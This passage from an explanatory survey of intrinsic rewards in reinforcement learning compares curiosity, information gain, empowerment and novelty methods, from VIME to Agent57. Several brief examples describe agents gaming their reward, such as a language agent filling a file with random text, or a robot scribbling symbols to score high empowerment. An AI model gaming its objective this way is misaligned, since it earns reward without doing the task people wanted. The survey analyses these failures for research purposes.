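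Even a bonus that fades can do harm while it lasts. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could easily find the task reward at the top of a map but follows a corridor along the bottom, because every new place there gives a bonus. An agent trained with RND did substantially worse than one trained on the score alone in the Atari game James Bond, but substantially better in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer usually doesn't know beforehand whether the bonus will help or hurt on a given task.

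Their method, EIPO, adjusts the balance automatically. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on a mixture:

r = (1 + α)·r_ext + r_int

α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, giving the task more weight, and falls when it earns more, letting the agent explore more freely. EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary agents in both James Bond and Montezuma's Revenge, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. This is much broader evidence than most bonus methods have, but the algorithm relies on approximations and has no proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

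Another approach starts from such a proof. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can safely add any reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end, so if the final potential is always zero, no route gains an advantage over another.

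Novelty bonuses don't have this form because they depend on the agent's whole history. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting them, which adds the bonus as usual and subtracts it all on the last step of the run. In small grid worlds, the method prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method and proves that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot exploit the converted bonus.

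Cancelling a bonus with a later penalty becomes a problem in long games, because later rewards count for less and the penalty must be larger to make up for it. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried cancelling bonuses at the end of each run of Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and the agent never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus after a single step worked better, but not as well as using the RND bonus without cancelling it.

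### When the bonus fades too early

A designer could instead phase the bonus out, so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues tested this too, steadily reducing the weight of the RND bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, because the agent still relied on the bonus to reach rewards it had already found.

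The same thing can happen without a schedule if the agent runs out of new things to see before it reaches the next reward. Pathak and colleagues took an ICM agent trained on the first level of Mario and ran it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on that level with curiosity as the only reward, it covered 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult spot, and everything before that spot was already familiar, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly got worse.

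Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, a method that keeps the bonus for as long as it lasts and corrects it only where it would change which action is best for the task. ADOPS estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately. If the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, ADOPS reduces the bonus until that action ranks lower again. If the bonus would make the best action look worse than another, ADOPS raises the bonus for the best action.

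The delivery robot example shows how this differs from removing the bonus. From the storeroom, going on to the workshop is worth 9 in task reward, while the side room offers no task reward, only a steady bonus of 20. With perfect estimates, and once the other bonuses have faded, ADOPS would cut the side room's bonus to just under 9. The robot would then prefer the workshop but would still receive a substantial reward for looking into the side room.

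In practice, the estimates are poor early in training, so the most successful version starts with the ordinary RND bonus and phases in the correction. Over 20 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, it scored higher than RND alone (p = 0.038) and far higher than the agent whose bonus had been phased out. The correction is a promising answer to both faults, but the comparison covers only one game, the advantage over RND alone is statistically modest, and the proof assumes accurate estimates, which a neural network can only approximate.

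An agent can forget what it has learned even when its bonus fades at the right time. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on curiosity alone, and it learned to lift cubes, carry them around and balance them on their edges. As each behaviour became predictable, it stopped earning reward, and the next one overwrote it. The researchers therefore saved copies of the policy during training and gave five of them, chosen at random, to a new agent as skills for lifting a red cube. Copies from the middle of training helped most, and the agent learned about as fast as one trained with a series of hand-designed rewards for the task.

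## How does rewarding information differ from rewarding surprise?

Rewarding surprise rewards an agent for watching television static, because every frame is surprising, even though the agent learns nothing from it. A reward for information gain counts only the part of surprise that the agent can learn from.

Let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know about the workings of its environment, such as where each door leads. The agent has a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it after every observation. The entropy H of a distribution measures its uncertainty in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities, 3 bits for eight. If h_t is the agent's history just before it observes s_t, the expected information gain is

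I(s_t; θ | h_t) = H(θ | h_t) − E[H(θ | h_t, s_t)]

or the uncertainty about θ before the observation, minus the average uncertainty after it.

Surprise can also be measured in bits, as −log₂ p(s_t | h_t), so an outcome with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show how the two quantities are related:

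expected surprise = I(s_t; θ | h_t) + H(s_t | h_t, θ)

The last term is irreducible noise, the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew θ exactly.

Suppose an agent can look at three displays a total of 100 times. The first flips a coin that the agent knows is fair. The second is a box with a fixed 0 or 1 inside, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. The third flips a weighted coin that lands on one side three times out of four, but the agent doesn't know which side.

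| Display | Expected surprise over 100 looks | Information gain | Irreducible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| Box with one unknown bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin weighted to an unknown side | 82 bits | 1 bit | 81 bits |

The first look into the box gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information. Later looks give neither, because the agent already knows what it will see. The weighted coin gives 0.81 bits of surprise per flip even to an agent that knows which side it favours. For an agent that doesn't know, learning the favoured side adds one bit in total, nearly all of it in the first few dozen flips.

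An agent rewarded for surprise can maximize its expected reward by watching the fair coin all 100 times, even though that is the only display it can't learn from. An agent rewarded for information would look into the box once and watch the weighted coin the other 99 times. Its total expected reward can never exceed its initial uncertainty, which is two bits here, whereas the total reward for surprise has no such limit.

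Information gain does not measure usefulness, however. The delivery robot would earn one bit for reading which of two workshops expects its parcel, and the same reward for learning an equally uncertain fact that affects no delivery.

### Measuring a change in beliefs

In a realistic task, θ might be the thousands of weights in a neural network, and exact updating is out of reach. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number. The centre of the curve is the best guess and its width is the uncertainty. After each step, VIME works out how the curves would shift if the network learned from that step, and rewards the size of the shift:

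r = r_ext + η·D_KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With exact beliefs, its average over the possible next observations equals the information gain defined above. VIME treats the weights as independent and estimates the shift from a single update step. It also divides each shift by a typical recent value, so the bonus measures how informative an observation is relative to recent ones, not how many bits of information it provides.

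Houthooft and colleagues wanted a method for robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, making it impractical to count visits to each state. For one simulated walker, a table with only ten ranges for each of its 26 state and action variables would need 10²⁶ entries. They tested VIME on three tasks: driving a car out of a valley, moving a cart to swing a pole upright, and making a simulated cheetah move five units forward. The agent received no reward until it reached the goal, which random movements almost never achieved. Adding a bonus for the Bayesian network's prediction error also worked poorly, but Houthooft and colleagues report that VIME succeeded in most cases.

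These tasks tested whether the agent could find a rare reward, not whether it could ignore noise. The results suggest that information gain is a better guide than prediction error even when there is no source of noise to distract the agent. The quality of the belief estimate also matters. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's network with one that models uncertainty better, kept the rest of the learning method the same, and found considerably more efficient exploration on all three test tasks.

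According to *VASE* (2019), VIME trains slowly because computing each reward takes a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network. A later method that rewarded plain surprise ran faster but performed less well.

### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use a simpler signal. Their agent has five world models instead of one. Each starts from different random settings and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

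r_int = average over k of ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f_k is model k's prediction and f̄ is the average prediction. The models' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as the models train on the same facts.

The fair coin shows why this bonus fades on noise. If each flip displays 0 or 1, a model trained to minimise its squared error ends up predicting 0.5. Every flip then produces a squared error of 0.25, so a bonus for prediction error never goes away. But all five models predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to about zero. The same should happen with non-random events that are too hard for the models to predict, such as where each key in a bunch will land when a robot arm pushes the bunch.

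Rewarding disagreement resists noise, and it doesn't seem to make exploration worse where there is little noise. Pathak and colleagues found that in Atari games with little randomness, agents without access to the score usually explored as well when rewarded for disagreement as when rewarded for prediction error, or slightly better.

Models can also agree without having learned anything, if their training is too similar. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found this problem in an ensemble that predicts future returns rather than future observations. Its members shared training targets and converged so closely that their variance was around 10⁻⁷, far too small to reflect what the agent still had to learn. The agent uses a count-based estimate instead.

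### Planning towards disagreement

Most intrinsic rewards reach the agent only after it has visited a place, when the place is already less new. The agent then learns to return to places that used to be new. Disagreement avoids this problem because it depends on the models' predictions and not on the actual outcome, so the agent can compute it before acting.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent on this property. Plan2Explore repeats three steps:

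1. It trains a world model, along with five small models that predict one step ahead, on all the experience so far.
2. It uses the world model to imagine sequences of future situations, and trains a policy to maximise the disagreement expected along them.
3. It follows that policy in the real environment and adds the results to its experience.

The paper derives the disagreement reward from the surprise identity. If each small model has the same fixed noise level, the noise term is constant, so the agent maximises information gain by maximising its total uncertainty about the next observation. This total grows as the models' predictions spread apart, but it has no formula simple enough to optimise directly, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the predictions instead.

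The main test covered 20 tasks with simulated bodies that the agent saw only as small images. Plan2Explore first explored without any task reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function, and it learned the task in imagination, with no further practice. Across the tasks, it performed almost as well as Dreamer, an agent of the same design that had received the task reward throughout, and it did better on a hopping task. A version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience did worse, as expected from the argument about stale novelty.

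Exploring without a task also left the agent better prepared for other tasks. Sekar and colleagues tested Dreamer on running backward and flipping after it had collected experience only while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. It did about as badly as random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks. Each experiment had only three training runs, and the environments were small enough to cover fairly thoroughly in about 1,000 episodes. The idea is still used in robotics. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to help a robot collect experience that improves its vision.

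### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress is the general name for rewards like the one in Schmidhuber's 1991 system, which pay for how much the agent's predictions improve because of what it has just observed. One common form is

r_int = log₂ p(s_t | after learning from s_t) − log₂ p(s_t | before)

For the box, the model gives the observed digit a probability of 1/2 before the look and 1 after it, so progress is one bit. For the fair coin, the probability stays at 1/2, so progress is zero.

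Learning progress and information gain differ for the weighted coin. Before the first flip, the agent gives each result a probability of 0.5. After it, the agent is 75% sure that the coin favours the side that came up, so it would give the same result a probability of 0.75·0.75 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.625. Learning progress is therefore log₂(0.625/0.5), or 0.32 bits, while the information gain is 0.19 bits. Learning progress is higher because the agent scores its new beliefs on the same observation that produced them.

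*Beyond Noisy-TVs* adapts learning progress to neural networks. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, subtracts the world model's current error from the error expected before the latest update, which a second network estimates. Comparing two stored versions of the model on a single observation would be simpler, but the result can be negative by chance even when the agent has learned something. In tests with added noise, agents using the method explored more of a 3-D maze and earned higher Atari scores than those using the alternatives.

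The paper's theorem assumes bell-shaped noise of the same size everywhere, and shows that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that both are zero together. It doesn't show that more information always brings more reward, although the paper suggests this by describing the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain.

Schmidhuber later proposed a related reward for finding a shorter description of everything the agent has observed. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if the agent updates its beliefs ideally, this reward equals the same Kullback–Leibler divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments.

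### What a sequence model's predictions can measure

All these methods have to keep retraining a model while the agent explores. In-context learning might avoid this, because a large sequence model, like those behind today's language models, can improve its predictions as it receives more data without changing its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether information gain can be calculated from such a model's predictions alone.

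The proof assumes an ideal model, trained on many environments, whose predictions match exact Bayesian updating. The reward may combine any finite number of the model's predicted probabilities, including predictions made with some past observations hidden. If the next state depends partly on chance and partly on the current state, no such reward gives an unbiased estimate of information gain in every environment. To show this, the proof constructs two environments with different information gains and shows that any such reward has the same expected value in both.

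Their own proposal shows where the bias comes from. It measures how much better the model predicts the rest of the run when it has seen s_t than when s_t is hidden:

r_sum = Σ [log p(later observation | history with s_t) − log p(later observation | history without s_t)]

Suppose a random gust of wind pushes a drone to one side. Seeing where the drone ended up helps predict where it will be next, so the agent is rewarded as if it had learned something, even if it already knows everything about drones and wind. The reward also leaves out anything s_t reveals about θ that later observations in the run don't. This second error disappears as the run gets longer, because the later observations reveal θ by themselves.

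Learning progress in its usual form cannot be computed in such environments, because the model would have to predict the latest step again with its updated beliefs, which a sequence model cannot do.

The result is better when each observation depends only on θ and the latest action, not on the agent's previous state. Many scientific experiments are like this, because one trial doesn't affect the next. In such cases, r_sum approaches the true information gain from below as the run gets longer. The agent can now also compute learning progress, using its model's probability that immediately repeating a trial would give the same result, but this overestimates the information gain.

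In the weighted coin example, with only one later flip to predict, r_sum for the first flip averages 0.05 bits, below the true value of 0.19, while learning progress is 0.32 bits, above it. More flips would bring r_sum closer to 0.19.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments that meet this condition. In one, the agent learned the shape of an unknown function by measuring it at points it chose, some much noisier than others. The agent rewarded for surprise went to the noisy points, and the function estimates from its data got worse as training went on, until they were worse than estimates from random measurements. The other environments were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game of discovering how potions transform stones. In Mastermind without noise, the agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task. When one colour of peg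 gave random results, it did worse than random guessing, while agents rewarded with r_sum or learning progress still did well.

These environments were chosen to fit the theory, and the sequence models had trained on exactly the right range of problems. Elmoznino and colleagues expect predictions to worsen when a trained policy collects data unlike the random data used in training. They also note that large language models are often poorly calibrated, so their probabilities may not be reliable enough for this purpose.

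### Does the reward lead to the best evidence?

An agent could maximise its intrinsic reward and still miss something it could easily have learned. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study when this happens in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, using a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits and random colours when the agent presses buttons, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it already knows exactly how the display works.

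The paper compares two policies by testing whether the record collected by one could be used to fake the record of the other. The faking procedure may use random numbers and wait as long as necessary, but it must get the probabilities right in every possible world without using information about which world is real. If policy A's record can be used to fake policy B's but not the reverse, A strictly dominates B, meaning A has learned everything B could and more.

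By this test, inspecting strictly dominates playing. An agent that inspected can generate display outputs from the known rule and copy what it heard of the alarm. An agent that played can't supply the missing answer, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. Any guessing method is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, so this agent's error is 1/2. The table gives this error for the best policies under several rewards, and an error of zero means that the policies miss nothing. The errors can't be used to rank the rewards, because some rewards needed their own small environments, in which the agent could read one hidden bit.

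| What the reward pays for | Environment and scoring | Error of the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Rare observations (pseudo-count) | Alarm, fixed length of 64 steps or more | 1/2 |
| Surprise | Alarm, later rewards discounted | 1/2 |
| Influence over observations (empowerment) | Alarm, later rewards discounted | 1/2 |
| Visiting varied states | Three states, later rewards discounted | 1/2 |
| Varied actions and outcomes | Five states, later rewards discounted | 1/3 |
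| Skills that lead to distinguishable states | Five states, long-run behaviour | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Information gain | Alarm, later rewards discounted | 0 |
| Information gain | Alarm, no discount and no time limit | 0 to 1/2 |

Rewards based on counts or surprise fail here because the display keeps producing varied, unpredictable outputs. Rewarding empowerment fails because the buttons let the agent control the display, and it would have to give up that control to carry out an inspection.

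Rewarding information gain meets the criterion when later rewards count for less, because inspection brings the answer sooner. Without a discount or a time limit, every policy earns the same two bits in total. A long enough silence makes a future alarm very unlikely on average, so an agent that skipped inspection eventually earns almost all the reward it missed. It still can't rule out a very late alarm, which the criterion counts as a failure, though a designer who cared only about average performance might not.

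How the reward measures a change in beliefs also matters. In another example, four unknown bits determine which of 16 equally likely worlds is the real one. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 probabilities, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 per bit, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward for learning less. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, because its total is the same however the evidence is divided.

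Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, a policy that strictly dominates another always earns more total information gain without discounting. If some policy can learn everything, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that do. The proof needs the worlds to have a smallest probability, a, so that an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any one world. The alarm could ring at any of infinitely many times, so there is no smallest probability.

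Sometimes no policy can learn everything. For example, an agent that can read only one of two hidden bits cannot learn both, whatever its reward. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such scores in general.

All of these results concern policies that maximise the reward exactly, not agents still in training. An agent that starts by choosing at random among the machine's three actions will inspect on about a third of its early runs, before training with a reward for surprise leads it to play. Its training data may therefore include evidence that the finished policy would never collect. Conversely, an agent rewarded for information gain still has to learn a good policy, using an approximate measure of its own uncertainty.

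## What does empowerment reward?

Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what it will later observe, measured in bits. It depends on what the agent could do, whereas surprise and information gain depend on what the agent observes. An agent rewarded for empowerment looks for situations in which it has many options, even if it has no use for them yet.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted a measure that any animal or machine could use to judge which situations are better, without a designer having to write a new one for each task. They noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, people for money, and Othello players for the number of moves open to them, all of which give them more options later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than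 not, even with no bottle to open.

### Measuring influence

The definition uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the agent's action A and the observation S′ that follows it from state s:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is the uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a television has eight channels showing different pictures, and a remote control has a button for each. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, the first term is 3 bits and the second is zero, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If the remote has only one button, which picks a channel at random, the agent can only choose whether to press it, and the mutual information is at most 1 bit. If every channel shows static, the agent can't tell the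 effect of one button from another, and the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information also depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always presses the same button has no uncertainty about the next picture, although it could have had any of the eight. Empowerment therefore takes the highest value over all possible ways of choosing:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can reliably get to a receiver. Here the agent sends by acting and receives by observing, and the environment is the channel. A can also be a sequence of n actions, with S′ as the observation after the last one. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of these sequences, because empowerment measures only what it could do.

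Empowerment rewards only influence that the agent can perceive. In a companion paper, also titled *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result.

### An agent on a grid

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it observes its own position. Each action has only one possible result, so the second term is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach.

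| Starting position | Cells within 1 step | Empowerment | Cells within 5 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 61 | 5.93 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 36 | 5.17 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 | 1.58 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |
| End of a long corridor | 2 | 1.00 bit | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises one-step empowerment will leave the corner, move away from the wall and then have no reason to go further, because every cell on the open floor scores the same. If it looks five steps ahead, it will keep going until the walls are out of range. It does this without being given a destination or any other task.

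In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells that were closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. They also put a box on an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. A box it couldn't push slightly lowered empowerment by blocking its way. The formula was the same in both cases, so nobody had to specify whether the box was useful.

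They suggest treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect. Empowerment is then zero, so the agent will avoid predators without a separate penalty for being eaten. But the same reasoning can keep an agent from doing its job. If the delivery robot could wait in the hallway, it would wait there forever rather than deliver the parcel, because delivery ends the run and leaves it with no options. Salge and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal where its empowerment is low.

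### Estimating empowerment from images

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical. With five actions and ten steps there are almost 10 million sequences to consider, and the agent needs to know the probability of every outcome of each one. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem manageable by using the fact that mutual information is the same in both directions:

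I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This form asks how well an observer could work out the agent's actions from where it started and where it ended up. A neural network called the decoder learns to do this from past experience. If q is the probability that it gives to the actions the agent really took, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | S′, s)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, so it never exceeds the true value, and it equals that value when the decoder is as good as possible.

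An agent in the corner of the grid that picks its five actions equally often has an action entropy of H(A | s) = 2.32 bits. A decoder that guesses blindly gives each action a probability of 1/5, and the bound is zero. A perfect decoder can identify the action whenever the agent has moved. If the agent is still in the corner, it may have chosen to stay or walked into either wall. Averaged over all outcomes, this uncertainty is 0.95 bits, which leaves a bound of 1.37 bits. To reach the full 1.58 bits, the agent also has to produce each of the three different outcomes with probability 1/3.

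The method therefore alternates between improving the decoder and improving the distribution over actions. Another network output learns to estimate a state's empowerment directly, and the agent can use an ordinary method such as Q-learning to reach states with high empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende report that this produced the same behaviour as calculating empowerment exactly, and that the method also worked from raw pixels on problems too large for exact calculation. The agent never has to predict an image, which is usually much harder than guessing an action.

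### Learning skills that look different

A related method rewards an agent for having several recognisable ways of behaving. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call theirs DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a number z at random, which tells it which skill to use until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, sees each state the agent visits and guesses z. The agent's reward is

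r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight equally likely skills, and measuring in bits, the agent earns 3 when the discriminator is certain and right, and nothing when it does no better than chance. The agent also earns more for acting as randomly as it can within each skill. This drives the skills apart, because an agent that moves erratically close to another skill's territory will often stray into it and be mistaken for the other. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the method as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

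Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On two simple control problems, some of the skills happened to solve the task. On three walking tasks, an agent that started from its best skill learned faster than one that started from scratch. However, the comparison didn't count the time spent learning the skills, and choosing the best one required the task reward.

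Skills can be easy to tell apart without being useful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that is in the middle of a circular area and assigns each skill a slice of it. The discriminator can tell the slices apart close to the centre, so the agent can earn its reward without exploring the rest of the area.

### Is this curiosity?

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity because, unlike most curiosity rewards, it is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that already has plenty of control can stay where it is, even if it knows little about its environment.

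Rewarding empowerment can keep an agent in one place. A remote control with 1,000 channels gives almost 10 bits of empowerment, even after the agent has watched them all. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls this "camping on a toy", and the alarm machine's buttons had the same effect. The paper proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy and making their actions less reliable as it runs low. An agent would then have to leave its toy from time to time to find food, or its empowerment would fall.

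What empowerment rewards also depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. In the combination lock, one-step empowerment is 1 bit at every position because the two buttons always lead to different places. The agent therefore has no incentive to get closer to the end. Looking too far ahead can also remove the incentive to prefer one position over another. In the 100-cell maze, given enough steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere.

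An agent also needs knowledge to estimate its empowerment, but empowerment gives it little reason to collect that knowledge. The exact calculation requires a model of what each action would do. The variational method uses a decoder instead, but the decoder must also be learned from experience, and a poor one underestimates empowerment. The agent may therefore undervalue places it doesn't know, whereas R-max is designed to overvalue them.

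Some researchers use empowerment for exploration. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) proposes a relatively simple way to approximate empowerment for this purpose. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests two reasons why it might work. The first is that the agent looks for states where many outcomes are possible and its own actions determine which one occurs. The second is that errors in its model may lead it to states where it still has something to learn.

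### Curiosity and control compared

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward in a small grid world. Lava killed the agent, and ice made it slip in unpredictable directions. The agent started in a corner room and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the map. Its reward was novelty, information gain, empowerment, or the sum or product of the last two.

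The first agent had a fixed list of states and only had to learn what its actions did. Over 10,000 steps and five runs, it discovered the most states when rewarded for information gain, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. When rewarded only for empowerment, it never left its starting state. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the map and discovered more states per death than with information gain alone.

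The agent's initial model probably explains why empowerment kept it at the start. In that model, every action is equally likely to lead to any state, so every untried state has zero empowerment. The starting state scores higher as soon as the agent has tried one action there.

The second agent was a version of Dreamer, which had to learn a representation of the world from images. When rewarded only for empowerment, it explored the whole starting room but never got through the gap. Combining the rewards helped here too, but less clearly.

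Mantiuk and colleagues then trained this agent without a task in four kinds of grid world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or partly random. Afterwards they gave it a task in new layouts. Training with novelty and information gain had prepared it better for the predictable worlds, and training with empowerment had prepared it better for the random ones. In predictable worlds, the agent rewarded for empowerment settled in open areas. When obstacles moved at random, it had to keep moving to stay in control, so it saw more. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone.

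The poor results for information gain in random worlds may partly reflect how it was measured. Dreamer's measure was how much an image changed the model's estimate of the current situation, which isn't the same as learning how the world works. A fair coin would earn this agent 1 bit on every flip, forever. The agent fixated on randomly moving walls, as one would expect from a reward for surprise. The empowerment measures were also simplified. Both covered only one step ahead, and Dreamer's assumed that the agent chose its actions at random instead of finding the distribution that maximizes empowerment. The study therefore supports combining the two rewards in small worlds, but it doesn't test empowerment over longer horizons.

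### Empowerment as a test of language agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to measure how capable an agent is, not to train it. The agents are language models that act in an environment by producing text. The method records what an agent does and estimates the mutual information between its actions and the state of the environment a random number of steps later, averaged over the states it visits. This "effective empowerment" measures the influence the agent has when it behaves normally, so an agent with many options scores low if it doesn't use them.

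The rationale for empowerment is that an agent with more influence over the future should earn more on average if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes. Real tasks usually reward only a few outcomes, and an agent can have a lot of influence without achieving any of them. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a robot maximises its empowerment by writing random symbols in a notebook. A language agent could also score well by filling a file with random text if the file counted as part of the environment's state.

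## What solved the hard-exploration Atari games?

In 2016, "Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation", which introduced pseudo-counts, sorted the Atari games by how hard they were to explore. The hardest group contained seven games with rare rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. By the spring of 2020, two very different methods, Agent57 and Go-Explore, had outscored the average human tester on all seven. Agent57 used an intrinsic reward, and the main version of Go-Explore did not. Because several teams tried different methods on the same games, their results help show what the games required.

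### Novelty within a game and over a lifetime

Most novelty bonuses fade for good as a place becomes familiar. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, point out that the agent then has no incentive to go back there, even if it has not yet explored what lies beyond. Their agent, NGU, receives a bonus that starts afresh in every episode:

r_int = r_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, r_episode, measures novelty within the current episode. The agent begins each episode with an empty memory. At every step it turns the screen into a list of features, using an inverse model like ICM's so that the features mostly describe what its actions can affect. It compares this list with the most similar ones in its memory to estimate n, the number of times it has been in such a situation during this episode, and receives roughly 1/√n. It then adds the list to its memory.

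The factor α measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It is an RND error, scaled so that an average error gives 1. Suppose the agent enters a room for the first time in the current game and r_episode is 1. The bonus is 1 if the agent knows the room well from earlier games, and 4 if the room is entirely new and α is 4.

The multiplier never drops below 1, so this bonus never disappears, and a policy trained on it would never optimize the score alone. NGU therefore trains a family of policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the bonus. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the score, but it also learns from the experience that the exploring policies collect. NGU averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features.

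### Agent57 and the human baseline

NGU used all its policies equally often, although some games need far more exploration than others. It beat the human baseline on 51 of 57 Atari games, but on the game Surround it did no better than random play. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) made three changes to NGU in *Agent57*.

Agent57 uses separate networks for the task reward and the novelty bonus. The paper illustrates the benefit with an empty room containing a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the score goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids the coin and visits the rest of the room. A single network had trouble learning both as the weight on the bonus grew, and two networks performed much better.

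Agent57 also has a controller that chooses one of 32 policies at the start of each episode. Each policy has its own bonus weight β and discount factor γ. The controller favours policies that have recently earned high game scores, gives some preference to those it has seldom tried, and sometimes picks one at random. On Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies that had short time horizons, and later moved to policies that gave more weight to the score and had longer horizons.

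The third change was to train on longer stretches of play, which helped the agent connect actions with distant results.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The baseline is modest. On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored about twice as high as the human tester, but the human record is 1.2 million points.

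Skiing was slow because the agent learns only at the end of a run how long it took to ski through a series of gates, including five seconds for every gate it missed. It has to work out which early actions added time, so it needs a discount factor very close to 1. This difficulty has little to do with finding rewards.

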